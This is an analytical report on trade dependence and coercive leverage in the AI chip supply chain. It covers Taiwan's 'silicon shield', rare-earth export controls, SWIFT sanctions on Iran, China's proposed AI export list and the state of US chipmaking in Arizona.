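Even if Copeland overstates his evidence, his theory exposes a gap in the simple test for restraint, in which a state holds back as long as the loss it expects from a rupture, C, exceeds its gain from defecting, G. A state may expect to lose the trade even if it behaves well. Let L be the loss from a cutoff, q the chance of one if the state defects, and p the chance of one if it does not. Then only the difference counts:

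C = (q − p) × L

Suppose a leading AI state would lose 10 without foreign chipmaking tools, and would gain 6 by breaking an agreement. Its suppliers are 90% likely to stop selling if it breaks the agreement and 10% likely to stop anyway. C is 8, so it keeps its word. If a few years of export disputes raise that 10% to 60%, C falls to 3 and the restraint fails, even though the tools are as valuable as before and the suppliers just as ready to punish. (These numbers are invented.)

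A threat to withhold tools therefore deters best when it clearly depends on the state's conduct and the state believes that supplies will continue if it behaves. The threat must also cover goods that the state cannot soon make or buy elsewhere. Copeland compares such goods to the petrol in a car, which is a tiny part of the car's weight, but the car cannot move without it. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on China to 145%, and China restricted exports of rare earths, the minerals that electronics makers need. By 12 May the two governments had agreed to much lower tariffs. Copeland credits the mineral restrictions for the agreement. The episode suggests that a supplier can make even a leading AI state back down in a trade dispute, though investors were also selling American government debt that April, which may also have influenced the decision.

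If the state doubts that good behaviour will protect its supplies, it has reason to replace them. It is more likely to do so when it has money, engineers and several years before the shortage becomes severe. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) notes that less than a year later the Chinese firm Huawei launched a phone with a chip that the ban was supposed to keep it from getting. The chip's makers had used older machines, at a higher cost.

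Scholars disagree about how much the ban sped up replacement. Copeland says that China had been seeking self-sufficiency in chips since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, and that the restrictions have slowed it overall, so he would keep them. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that broad and inconsistent controls give China the strongest possible reason to escape its dependence, and that with each step it takes, it would lose less in a war over Taiwan. They cite assessments that China will have no working EUV machine of its own before 2030. They would limit controls to technology with direct military uses and state the conditions for lifting them, which would lower p in the formula above.

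Seizure is most tempting when a state cannot replace the goods in time, can use what it captures, and has a worsening chance of winning a war. Japan met all of these conditions in 1941, partly because an oil field keeps producing under a new owner. A captured chip factory, by contrast, would lose its foreign suppliers. In their academic study *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence*, Pham and Scholten point out that the most advanced factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, need American design software, Japanese chemicals, and Dutch machines containing German optics and lasers. They argue that China would have more reason to invade if Taiwan could make advanced chips entirely from its own inputs. More generally, they conclude that trade in goods made across several countries deters war better than ordinary trade, because a conqueror cannot take the earlier stages of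 production.

This reasoning applies to a state that wants to use the factories. A state that has already lost access to the best chips might be content to see its rival lose them too. Copeland's first step makes this problem worse, since he holds that a state's position relative to its rivals is what counts.

### Does Taiwan's chip industry protect it?

Taiwanese factories make about 90% of the most advanced chips. The idea that this protects the island is called the "silicon shield". *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Stockholm think tank ISDP, divides it into two claims. China may hold back because a war would disrupt chip imports it largely depends on, and other countries, above all the United States, may defend Taiwan because they need the chips.

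Some analysts think Taiwan's chips make it worth taking. In Quartz's *The U.S. and China are in a 'new Cold War'*, an interview with the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, one danger of an invasion is that China would control TSMC and gain the upper hand in technology. A 2024 Baker Institute paper by Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson counts the chips among the reasons to defend Taiwan, and warns that China could gain a near-monopoly if it took the island with little fighting. But an appendix to the paper describes ways an attempt to control TSMC could fail.

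If China took Taiwan by bombardment, it would probably get damaged factories and no foreign support. If Taiwan instead gave in under pressure, the factories and engineers would survive, and foreign governments would have to decide whether to cut off a working industry that their own economies needed.

Taiwan could threaten to destroy the factories itself. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, find that this threat has limited credibility. The government would have to wreck its own country's most valuable industry at the moment of invasion. Remote shutdown is a more credible threat, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines this way.

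Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) rejects the second claim, even though it grants that only TSMC and Samsung can reliably make advanced logic chips at scale. Another writer in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth for a different reason, arguing that Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most, while the United States has wanted to keep it out of Communist hands since 1945. That date is too early, since President Truman said in January 1950 that he would not intervene and changed his mind only when the Korean War began that June. Still, the United States protected Taiwan for decades before it needed the island's chips, so it might continue to do so if it no longer needed them.

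Copeland thinks a Chinese attack on Taiwan is unlikely, mainly because China has so much other trade to lose. By his figures, China's exports and imports equal 38% of its income, and a complete break with the United States could shrink its economy by 15 to 17%. On this view, China's other trade protects Taiwan more than chips do, and that protection would weaken if China began to expect a general trade cutoff.

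Depending on Taiwan also gives its friends a reason to find other suppliers. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) compares Taiwan with the American Confederacy, which held back its cotton in 1861 to pressure Britain, but British mills found more in India and Egypt. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, though Taiwan has called a move on that scale impossible. Pham and Scholten warn that the United States will be less willing to defend Taiwan if it can do without the island's factories.

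A state can also use its role as protector to demand an industry it depends on, without invading. Lomberg (2025), in *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?*, describes American pressure on Taiwan, voiced by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to move half its chip production to the United States or risk losing military protection. Taiwan's chips gave the United States a reason to protect the island, but the United States could also use that protection as leverage to demand the chip production.

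## Who gains leverage when dependence is unequal?

In January 2025 the Trump administration threatened a 25% tariff on Colombian goods unless Colombia let American military planes carrying deported migrants land. The United States bought more than a quarter of Colombia's exports, while Colombia supplied about 0.5% of American imports. Within a day the White House announced that Colombia had accepted its terms. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) lists the episode among recent threats to stop buying a country's goods. Trade between the two countries made it hard for Colombia to refuse, but did not stop the United States from making the demand.

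### Hirschman on influence through trade

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written with German pressure on weaker neighbours in mind, is the classic account of how trade gives one country leverage over another. Any government can stop trade at its own border, but the influence this gives it over a partner depends on how hard the partner would find it to do without the trade. Doing without it is harder if the partner gains a lot from the trade, if replacing it would be slow and painful, and if powerful groups in the partner country depend on it for their income.

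Hirschman called this the influence effect and distinguished it from the supply effect, in which trade makes a state stronger by bringing in materials it might need in a war. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths and move their trade towards reliable partners.

Adam Smith thought free trade would solve the problem of dependence, because trade would run in many small channels and losing one would matter little. Hirschman doubted this and devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. The modern version adds up the squares of each partner's share of that trade. A country that sells a quarter of its exports to each of four partners scores 0.25, and one that sells 70% to one partner and 10% to each of three others scores 0.52.

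In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2024) tested Hirschman's ideas on pairs of countries over about 20 years. They measured a seller's power over a buyer by the seller's share of the buyer's imports, either overall or in the sectors where that share is highest. Taiwan has power over many countries because of its chips, and Germany is vulnerable to China because it needs several Chinese minerals. When dependence within a pair became more lopsided, the two governments negotiated more. This would be expected if threats had become more credible, but the number of negotiations does not show which government gave way.

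Liu and Yang also found that governments build up this power on purpose. When a close election abroad soured relations between two countries, they changed their trade to gain more power over each other. Dependence on imports affected negotiation more than dependence on exports did, probably because losing a supplier hurts a buyer more than losing a customer hurts a seller. If so, a leading AI state's foreign suppliers have more power over it than its foreign customers do.

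### Wagner's objection

In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, Wagner (1988) argued that unequal dependence does not by itself bring political influence, because the stronger side may already have used its bargaining power to get a better price.

Suppose a large country sells a small one an AI service that has no substitute and is worth 100 a year to the small country. If the price is already 100, the small country gains nothing from the deal, so it has no reason to fear losing it. If the large country also wants a vote at the United Nations that would cost the small country 20, it has to lower its price to 80. In effect it buys the vote for 20, which it would do only if the vote were worth more than that to it. It could buy a vote on the same terms from a country that did not depend on it at all.

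Suppose the price is 60. The small country gains 40 a year, so the large country can demand anything that costs the small one less than 40. The large country has this influence only because it charged less than it could have.

Customers often pay less for a good than it is worth to them, because private firms set most prices and compete with one another. The sellers' government can then threaten to take that benefit away by stopping sales. Clayton and colleagues similarly find that a threat to stop selling is strong when the good is cheap and the customer has come to use a lot of it. A leading AI state whose firms charged monopoly prices would be richer, but it would have less to threaten its customers with.

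### Networks with a hub

Hirschman mostly thought about trade between pairs of countries. But a state can also hurt a country it barely trades with, if that country's dealings with everyone else pass through something the state controls. In a 2019 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence", the use of control over a central point in an economic network to watch others, deny them access or coerce them.

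Farrell and Newman use network theory to explain why such central points exist. A hundred banks would need 4,950 lines to connect each one directly to every other, but only a hundred to connect through one hub. A new bank gains most by joining the network that most other banks already use, which makes that network more attractive to the next bank and leaves rival networks too small to compete. Networks that grow this way end up with a few very well connected hubs, and many of the important ones are in the United States.

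A state can use a hub to watch the traffic and learn what its rivals are buying and whom they are paying, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that one guard could see every cell. It can also shut a rival out of the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To exploit a network hub, a state needs effective jurisdiction over it and laws and agencies able to use that jurisdiction. A state may host a hub but have no legal power to order the firm that runs it to hand over records. Farrell and Newman examined the internet and SWIFT, the service through which banks send one another payment instructions, because American jurisdiction over the two differs, as does the ability of American laws and agencies to use it.

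### Iran and SWIFT

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that thousands of banks use to tell each other what to pay. It does not move money itself, but banks that cannot use it have trouble sending those instructions.

The United States first used SWIFT to gather information. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records, some of which were stored on a server in Virginia. The programme was secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006.

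Over the following years, American officials pressed European banks to stop financing Iran's trade, even with third countries, because of Iran's nuclear programme. According to Clayton and colleagues, a bank that refused risked losing access to American funding and settlement. For most large banks, that access was worth far more than any business with Iran.

In early 2012 American senators advanced a bill to punish SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. That March the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT cut off about thirty of them. According to Geopolx's *Weaponized Interdependence*, Iran could no longer receive payments for its oil or pay for imports through normal channels. Its oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013. The SWIFT cutoff contributed to that drop, as did the European Union's decision to stop buying Iranian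 oil in 2012 and American threats against other buyers.

In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from the sanctions, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) points out that Farrell and Newman explain why a hub state has leverage but not how pressure operates through the target's domestic politics. In Iran, a different election result might have delayed or prevented the concession.

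The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. The European Union still supported the agreement and forbade European companies to obey the American sanctions, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks that November. European governments then set up INSTEX, their own channel for trade with Iran. It handled one transaction and closed in 2023.

The United States, a leading state, left an agreement that its trade partners wanted to keep, and its very large trade ties with Europe did not hold it back. European banks and companies had more to lose from a break with the United States than from disobeying their own governments, so the same ties helped the United States pull them out as well.

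### How much a hegemon can demand

Clayton and colleagues have turned this reasoning into a model, in which a hegemon is a state that can threaten others across many economic ties at once. According to *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026), the model starts from the observation that such pressure is a bargaining problem, like war, in which power depends on what each side would have without a deal.

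In the model, a target country can keep the trade by accepting the burden of the hegemon's demands. If it refuses, it loses whatever the hegemon controls and has to rely on the next best supplier, its outside option. It complies as long as complying leaves it better off. The most the hegemon can demand is therefore the value of staying in the relationship minus the value of the outside option.

When the hegemon threatens to stop selling an input, the target's loss is approximately

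loss = s / (σ − 1) × log(1 / (1 − Ω))

Here s is the share of the target's spending that goes on the input, and Ω is the part of that spending that the hegemon and its allies control. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a number for how easily other suppliers can replace them. (The full formula also allows for diminishing returns, which this version leaves out.) If a country spends 5% of its income on a service, it would lose this much:

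| Share of the service the hegemon controls | Income lost if it is hard to replace (σ = 2) | Income lost if it is easier to replace (σ = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 85% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 13.9% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 20.6% | 5.6% |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 2, going from 85% to 95% control adds more to the hegemon's power than the first 50% did, because the target is losing its last real alternative. The formula does not work if σ is 1 or less, because production then stops without the input. That case may be closer to the truth for advanced chips in the months after a cutoff.

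If the hegemon controls 95% of the service and σ is 2, the target will accept any demand that costs it less than 13.9% of its income. If the target builds its own service and cuts the hegemon's share to 85%, that limit falls to 9.0%. A target that expects the hegemon to demand the maximum would therefore be willing to pay almost 5% of its income every year for a service worse than the one it already has.

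*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) estimates that much of America's power comes from financial services. The United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that other countries use. China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

A hegemon can also combine its threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the same economists, argues that a threat to cut off both dollars and chips works better than separate threats, because a country that breaks one promise loses both. Combining threats can also help the target. A poor country that would lose its trade with China if it defaulted on a Chinese loan can borrow more, since default is less likely. China can then ask for political concessions in return.

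These models deal mainly with what the target loses. The hegemon also loses, since it has to find another buyer for whatever it stops selling, so it may prefer not to carry out its threat after a refusal. But Clayton and colleagues note that the hegemon threatens many countries. Carrying out one threat can be worth the lost trade because it warns the others, so losing trade with one small partner is a weak restraint.

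Partners that can leave are a stronger restraint on a dominant state. In the simplest version of the 2026 model, every country expects coercion and cuts itself off from the hegemon's financial system completely. They all end up poorer than they would have been without the coercion, and the hegemon loses its power over them. The hegemon would therefore do better to bind itself in advance, for instance through an international organisation, so that its partners feel safe enough to stay. On this account, a leading state might follow rules out of self-interest, even if no one could punish it for breaking them.

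This restraint depends on how easily the dominant state's partners can leave. In the model, partners build their alternatives before the hegemon makes its demands. Europe, however, set up INSTEX, a channel for trade with Iran, after US sanctions had returned, and hardly anyone used it. A leading AI state would have little reason to reassure customers who could not build comparable AI systems or buy them elsewhere.

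### China's rare earths

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, which go into the magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance systems. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths but refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China had dominated refining for many years before 2020, when it passed a general export control law that gave it the kind of legal machinery Farrell and Newman's second condition requires.

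| Date | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Bans sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States | Widens its limits on sales of chips and chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | Requires export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | Raises tariffs on most of the world, and on China most of all |
| October 2025 | Extends licensing to goods made abroad that contain as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths | Threatens a further 100% tariff and a ban on sales of critical software |
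| November 2025 | Suspends the October rules and the December 2024 ban for a year | Cuts its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47% |
| November 2026 | Extends both suspensions, but only until January 2027 | Extends its side of the truce, but tightens limits on Chinese use of AI chips in overseas data centres |

China's October 2025 rules would have made foreign companies in third countries ask Beijing for permission to sell their own products. The United States has long applied its chip controls to foreign factories in a similar way. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), Farrell and Newman argue that the United States used chokepoints largely alone for over two decades and is now learning what it is like to have them used against it. They date the change to the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China in June 2025.

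The threat was credible partly because China earns little from selling rare earths and so would lose little by carrying it out. Buyers, however, need rare earths to make much more valuable goods. The minerals on China's lists differ widely in how hard they are to replace. China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025 but only 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). By the logic of Clayton and colleagues' formula, the gallium ban gives China much more leverage than the antimony ban, because antimony buyers can turn to the mines that produce the other 64%.

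There are few measurements of the effects on trade. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports that Chinese rare-earth exports rose by 75% between September and October 2025 after falling for three months. The falls are consistent with tightening supply. The rebound came before China suspended its October rules, so the suspension cannot have caused it, though buyers may have rushed to stockpile while they could.

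The political effects are easier to see. The United States lowered its tariffs and suspended for a year a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China gave up less than it may seem, because it kept its licensing requirements for the seven rare earths and its ban on sales to American military users. The White House announced that China would issue general licences that in effect removed the April controls, but 段 (2025) noted at the time in *美中稀土戰暫停* that Beijing had not confirmed this. A year later the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still pressing China to carry out its commitments.

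Dependence on Chinese minerals has restrained American tariffs much more than it has restrained the American effort to stay ahead in AI, including controls on AI chips. Even after the truce, Trump said that Nvidia's latest chips would not go to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). In November 2026 the United States announced its rules on overseas data centres a few days before Trump met Xi Jinping, and China complained that the rules broke the two leaders' understandings. The American government may value its lead in AI more than its tariffs. China may also be holding back, because a ban on American software could hurt it badly.

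The latest extensions of the truce also run for only two months. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stresses that China has extended the suspension of its export ban but kept its system of controls. If Copeland is right about expectations, both sides have little reason to rely on each other's supplies and good reason to replace them.

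### AI on China's control list

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Six of the 23 would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A duty to register exports of these technologies took effect at once, but the bans and licences were still a draft when the comment period ended on 15 November.

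The most important item for AI developers covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company would need a licence to export it if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed the size threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

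The draft has large, deliberate gaps. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet without a licence, and that technology already public would be exempt. Companies that publish their models openly could get automatic approval.

China's commerce ministry says its proposal to add AI and other technologies to its list of banned and restricted technology exports does not target any country and is meant to keep AI safe and under control, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). ChinaTalk describes the list in recent years as "a toolbox of weaponizable dependencies". A precedent for that reading is China's addition of algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business, according to The Straits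 Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The announcement helps China meet both of Farrell and Newman's conditions. Through registration, the ministry would learn who is buying which technology, which a government needs to know before deciding what to withhold. Moving a company abroad would no longer put its technology out of China's reach. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review later undid the deal. Under the new rules, a similar sale would need a licence.

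Other countries do not depend on China for AI models as they do for rare earths. A foreign company that lost access to a Chinese model could switch to an American one, and nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. China would gain real leverage only if foreign firms came to depend on Chinese models whose weights are not public.

The proposal may matter more for countries that rely on American AI, which know that access can stop suddenly. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep foreign citizens from using some of its most capable models, though it later lifted the order, according to *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. Chinese models are these countries' most obvious alternative. In a paper on two rival hegemons, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger note that a stronger rival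 gives targeted countries a better alternative. If China began to refuse licences for its best new models, these countries would have less to fall back on, and American leverage over them would grow.

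## What does a leading AI state still need from abroad to build its computing power?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but they depend on foreign factories and machines to make them. Nvidia typically designs its processors in California with mostly American software. TSMC makes them in Taiwan or Arizona with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, then joins them in Taiwan to memory chips, mainly from South Korea. The finished processors go into data centres that may wait years for foreign-made transformers.

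The table lists the foreign dependency at each stage. Its replacement times are rough estimates of how long the United States would take to replace the foreign supplier, based on how long recent plants and machines have taken. The shares for memory, wafers, photoresists and transformers are approximate industry figures for 2025.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration | Time to replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
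| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), with mirrors from Zeiss (Germany) | One maker of each | Ten years or more |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | Factories in Taiwan make about 90% | Four to five years for each new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | SK Hynix makes more than half | Three to five years |
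| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with smaller rivals | TSMC packages most AI processors | Two to three years |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan), and three other large makers | The two Japanese firms make about half | Three to five years |
| Advanced photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) | Japanese firms make about 90% | Several years |
| Refined minerals | Chinese refiners | 99% of primary gallium, 91% of magnet rare earths | Two to ten years, depending on the mineral |
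| Large power transformers | Many firms in Asia, Europe and North America | Imports meet about 80% of American demand | Two to four years' wait for an order |

### From bare silicon to a working processor

A chip starts as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. The factory coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it, and prints a pattern on it. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the process dozens of times. Engineers tune each photoresist to one factory's process and may test a new one for a year or more before they use it on valuable wafers. An American chemical firm that learned to make a good photoresist would therefore still have to go through this tuning and testing before its product could replace a Japanese one.

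Japan has used this dependency once. In 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime labour, it tightened controls on exports of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan still granted licences and partly because Samsung reportedly bought photoresist from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. South Korea then paid its own firms to develop substitutes.

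For the finest patterns, the factory needs an EUV machine. It fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a hot gas that gives off light of a very short wavelength. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, which only Zeiss can polish smoothly enough. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, report that ASML sells only about 40 of its most advanced machines a year, starting at around $220 million each, and that its old rivals Nikon and Canon no longer compete with it. They expect a replacement to take years. ASML's own history suggests it would take more than a few years, since the company delivered its first prototypes in 2006 and chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until about 2019.

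TSMC, Samsung and Intel can all make very advanced processors, but TSMC has most of the AI business. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that every AI customer was working with TSMC, according to NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations that fit more circuits into the same area.

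An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked so that data reaches the processor quickly. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. One of them, Micron, is American, but it has made its HBM mostly in Taiwan and Japan, so the United States still depends on production abroad.

Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and Wei said demand still exceeded supply even though TSMC adds a lot of capacity every year.

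Data centres wait years for large transformers because demand has outgrown what factories can produce, but a buyer whom one country refuses can join the waiting list in another. Transformers are therefore not a chokepoint as Wood (2026) uses the term in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, which reserves it for a concentrated point that a wider system must pass through and warns against applying it to every shortage.

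### How much chipmaking had moved to America by late 2026

TSMC bought land in Arizona in 2020. By December 2026 it employed 3,500 people there and had pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States, according to WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*. The Biden administration had contributed $6.6 billion. On 4 December, TSMC's C.C. Wei announced a further $100 billion, but EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that the total is still $265 billion in the latest formal statements from TSMC and the American government.

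The pledges far exceed what has been built. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) reports that TSMC gave no construction timeline for the $100 billion it added to its pledge that July and said the pace would depend on demand. A single 2-nanometre factory costs $25 billion to $35 billion.

| TSMC's Arizona site | Process | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory 1 | 4 nm | Raising output, and profitable by July 2026 |
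| Factory 2 | 3 nm | Built, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Factory 3 | 2 nm and finer | Equipment due to arrive from September 2027 |
| Factory 4 | 2 nm and finer | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth phase | 2 nm or finer | Ground broken in December 2026 |

Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports the progress of factories 1, 3 and 4. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gives the date for factory 2, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) gives its manufacturing process.

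TSMC's Arizona site makes many chips, but only a small share of the company's total. It supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If these are about the size of an iPhone processor, a wafer yields roughly 500 good ones, so Apple's order takes about 200,000 wafers. That would be a little over 1% of TSMC's 2024 capacity of about 17 million wafers a year, which includes older processes. The site's full share is somewhat higher because Nvidia, AMD and others also buy from it.

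Arizona will also stay behind Taiwan for some years. TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in Taiwan in late 2025 and expects to more than double that capacity in 2027, the year Arizona starts making 3-nanometre chips. A newer process, A14, is due in 2028. Observer reports that the company has 13 factories and packaging plants under way in Taiwan and five or six overseas, some of them outside the United States. Wei said in 2025 that Arizona would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and finer once the company completed its then-current plans.

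Packaging is the weakest part of the American effort. TSMC still sends every Nvidia Blackwell processor it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026). *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports the same of the site's first GB300 processors. If Taiwan's chip plants shut down, Arizona could keep making processors but could not turn most of them into usable AI chips. TechSpot reports that the Arizona campus could eventually have two packaging plants, but according to NOWnews, in October Wei was still evaluating packaging capacity in the United States. Intel already packages chips in New Mexico, and the American firm Amkor plans to start production at an Arizona plant in 2028.

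American memory plants are no further along. At the end of 2025, Micron expected a new Idaho factory to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a second Idaho factory to be operating by the end of 2028, and a New York site to start production around 2030. SK Hynix planned to start packaging HBM in Indiana in 2028, using memory chips from South Korea. If these dates hold, the United States will depend on Asian factories for nearly all its HBM until at least 2027 and for much of it into the 2030s.

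Companies other than TSMC also make, or plan to make, processors in the United States. Intel makes chips in Arizona with its most advanced process, and Samsung has been building a factory in Texas. Elon Musk's Terafab project, which involves Tesla and SpaceX, aims for a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer. Musk admits that this schedule is very uncertain. A new factory also takes time to produce enough good chips, and customers have to redesign a chip to move it from one company's process to another's.

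Moving chip production to the United States protects the country against a war or blockade around Taiwan, and against a Taiwanese government that might want to stop exports. It does much less to reduce dependence on ASML, Zeiss or the Japanese chemical firms, because a factory in Phoenix needs the same machines and photoresists as one in Tainan. The Phoenix factory also needs Chinese minerals. Observer reports that TSMC has held early talks with its toolmakers about equipment with fewer rare-earth parts, to limit any damage from Chinese export restrictions.

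### China's opposite problem

China's strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of those of the United States. It refines most of the minerals in the table and is the world's largest maker of transformers, so it can build and power data centres quickly. Its manufacturers can also supply most of the ordinary parts of a server. But it cannot buy EUV machines, and in December 2024 the United States also restricted China's purchases of HBM.

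Chinese chipmakers have worked around the loss of EUV by buying many older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they spent more than $13 billion on these machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in China. Huawei uses them to make its Ascend AI processors. Making the chips this way takes repeated exposures, which spoil more of them, so China gets fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does. It can partly make up for this by spending more and by using its plentiful electricity to run larger numbers of weaker chips.

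China also depends on ASML to maintain these machines, which need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the share of good chips from Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing them. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC hold enough tools for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales alone would hurt them slowly.

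China's best hope of escaping this dependence is to build its own EUV machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen reportedly had a prototype by 2025 that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML took about 13 years to get from prototypes to mass production. China may need less time because it knows that the method works and has hired engineers with experience of it.

### Could the Dutch refuse to sell to the United States?

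The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, but the United States has done more than the Dutch government to decide where it may sell. The Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China, for instance, followed heavy American pressure. The Netherlands therefore seems to have less hold over a leading AI state than ASML's monopoly would suggest.

American export law can reach a machine built in another country if it contains American parts or depends on American technology. The usual threshold for American content is 25% of the machine's value, but the government can lower it, and in 2023 cut it to zero for certain DUV machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. ASML cannot easily avoid these rules by redesigning its EUV machines, because it makes their light source in San Diego, at Cymer, which it bought in 2013, and the machines are based partly on research at American national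 laboratories.

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would go further, giving the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. The deadline could move by up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). After that, if diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose restrictions itself, including on repairs and software updates for machines already in Chinese factories. The bill's sponsors hoped to pass it as part of the annual defence bill.

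Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. A week later, the Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that he wanted to make sure the bill did not pass. China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, and that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break Chinese law to obey American law.

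Each side also says the other's policy would help China replace ASML. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argues that tighter restrictions would speed up China's work on competing machines. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out anyway. Both could be right, in which case the dispute is about how soon China will replace ASML.

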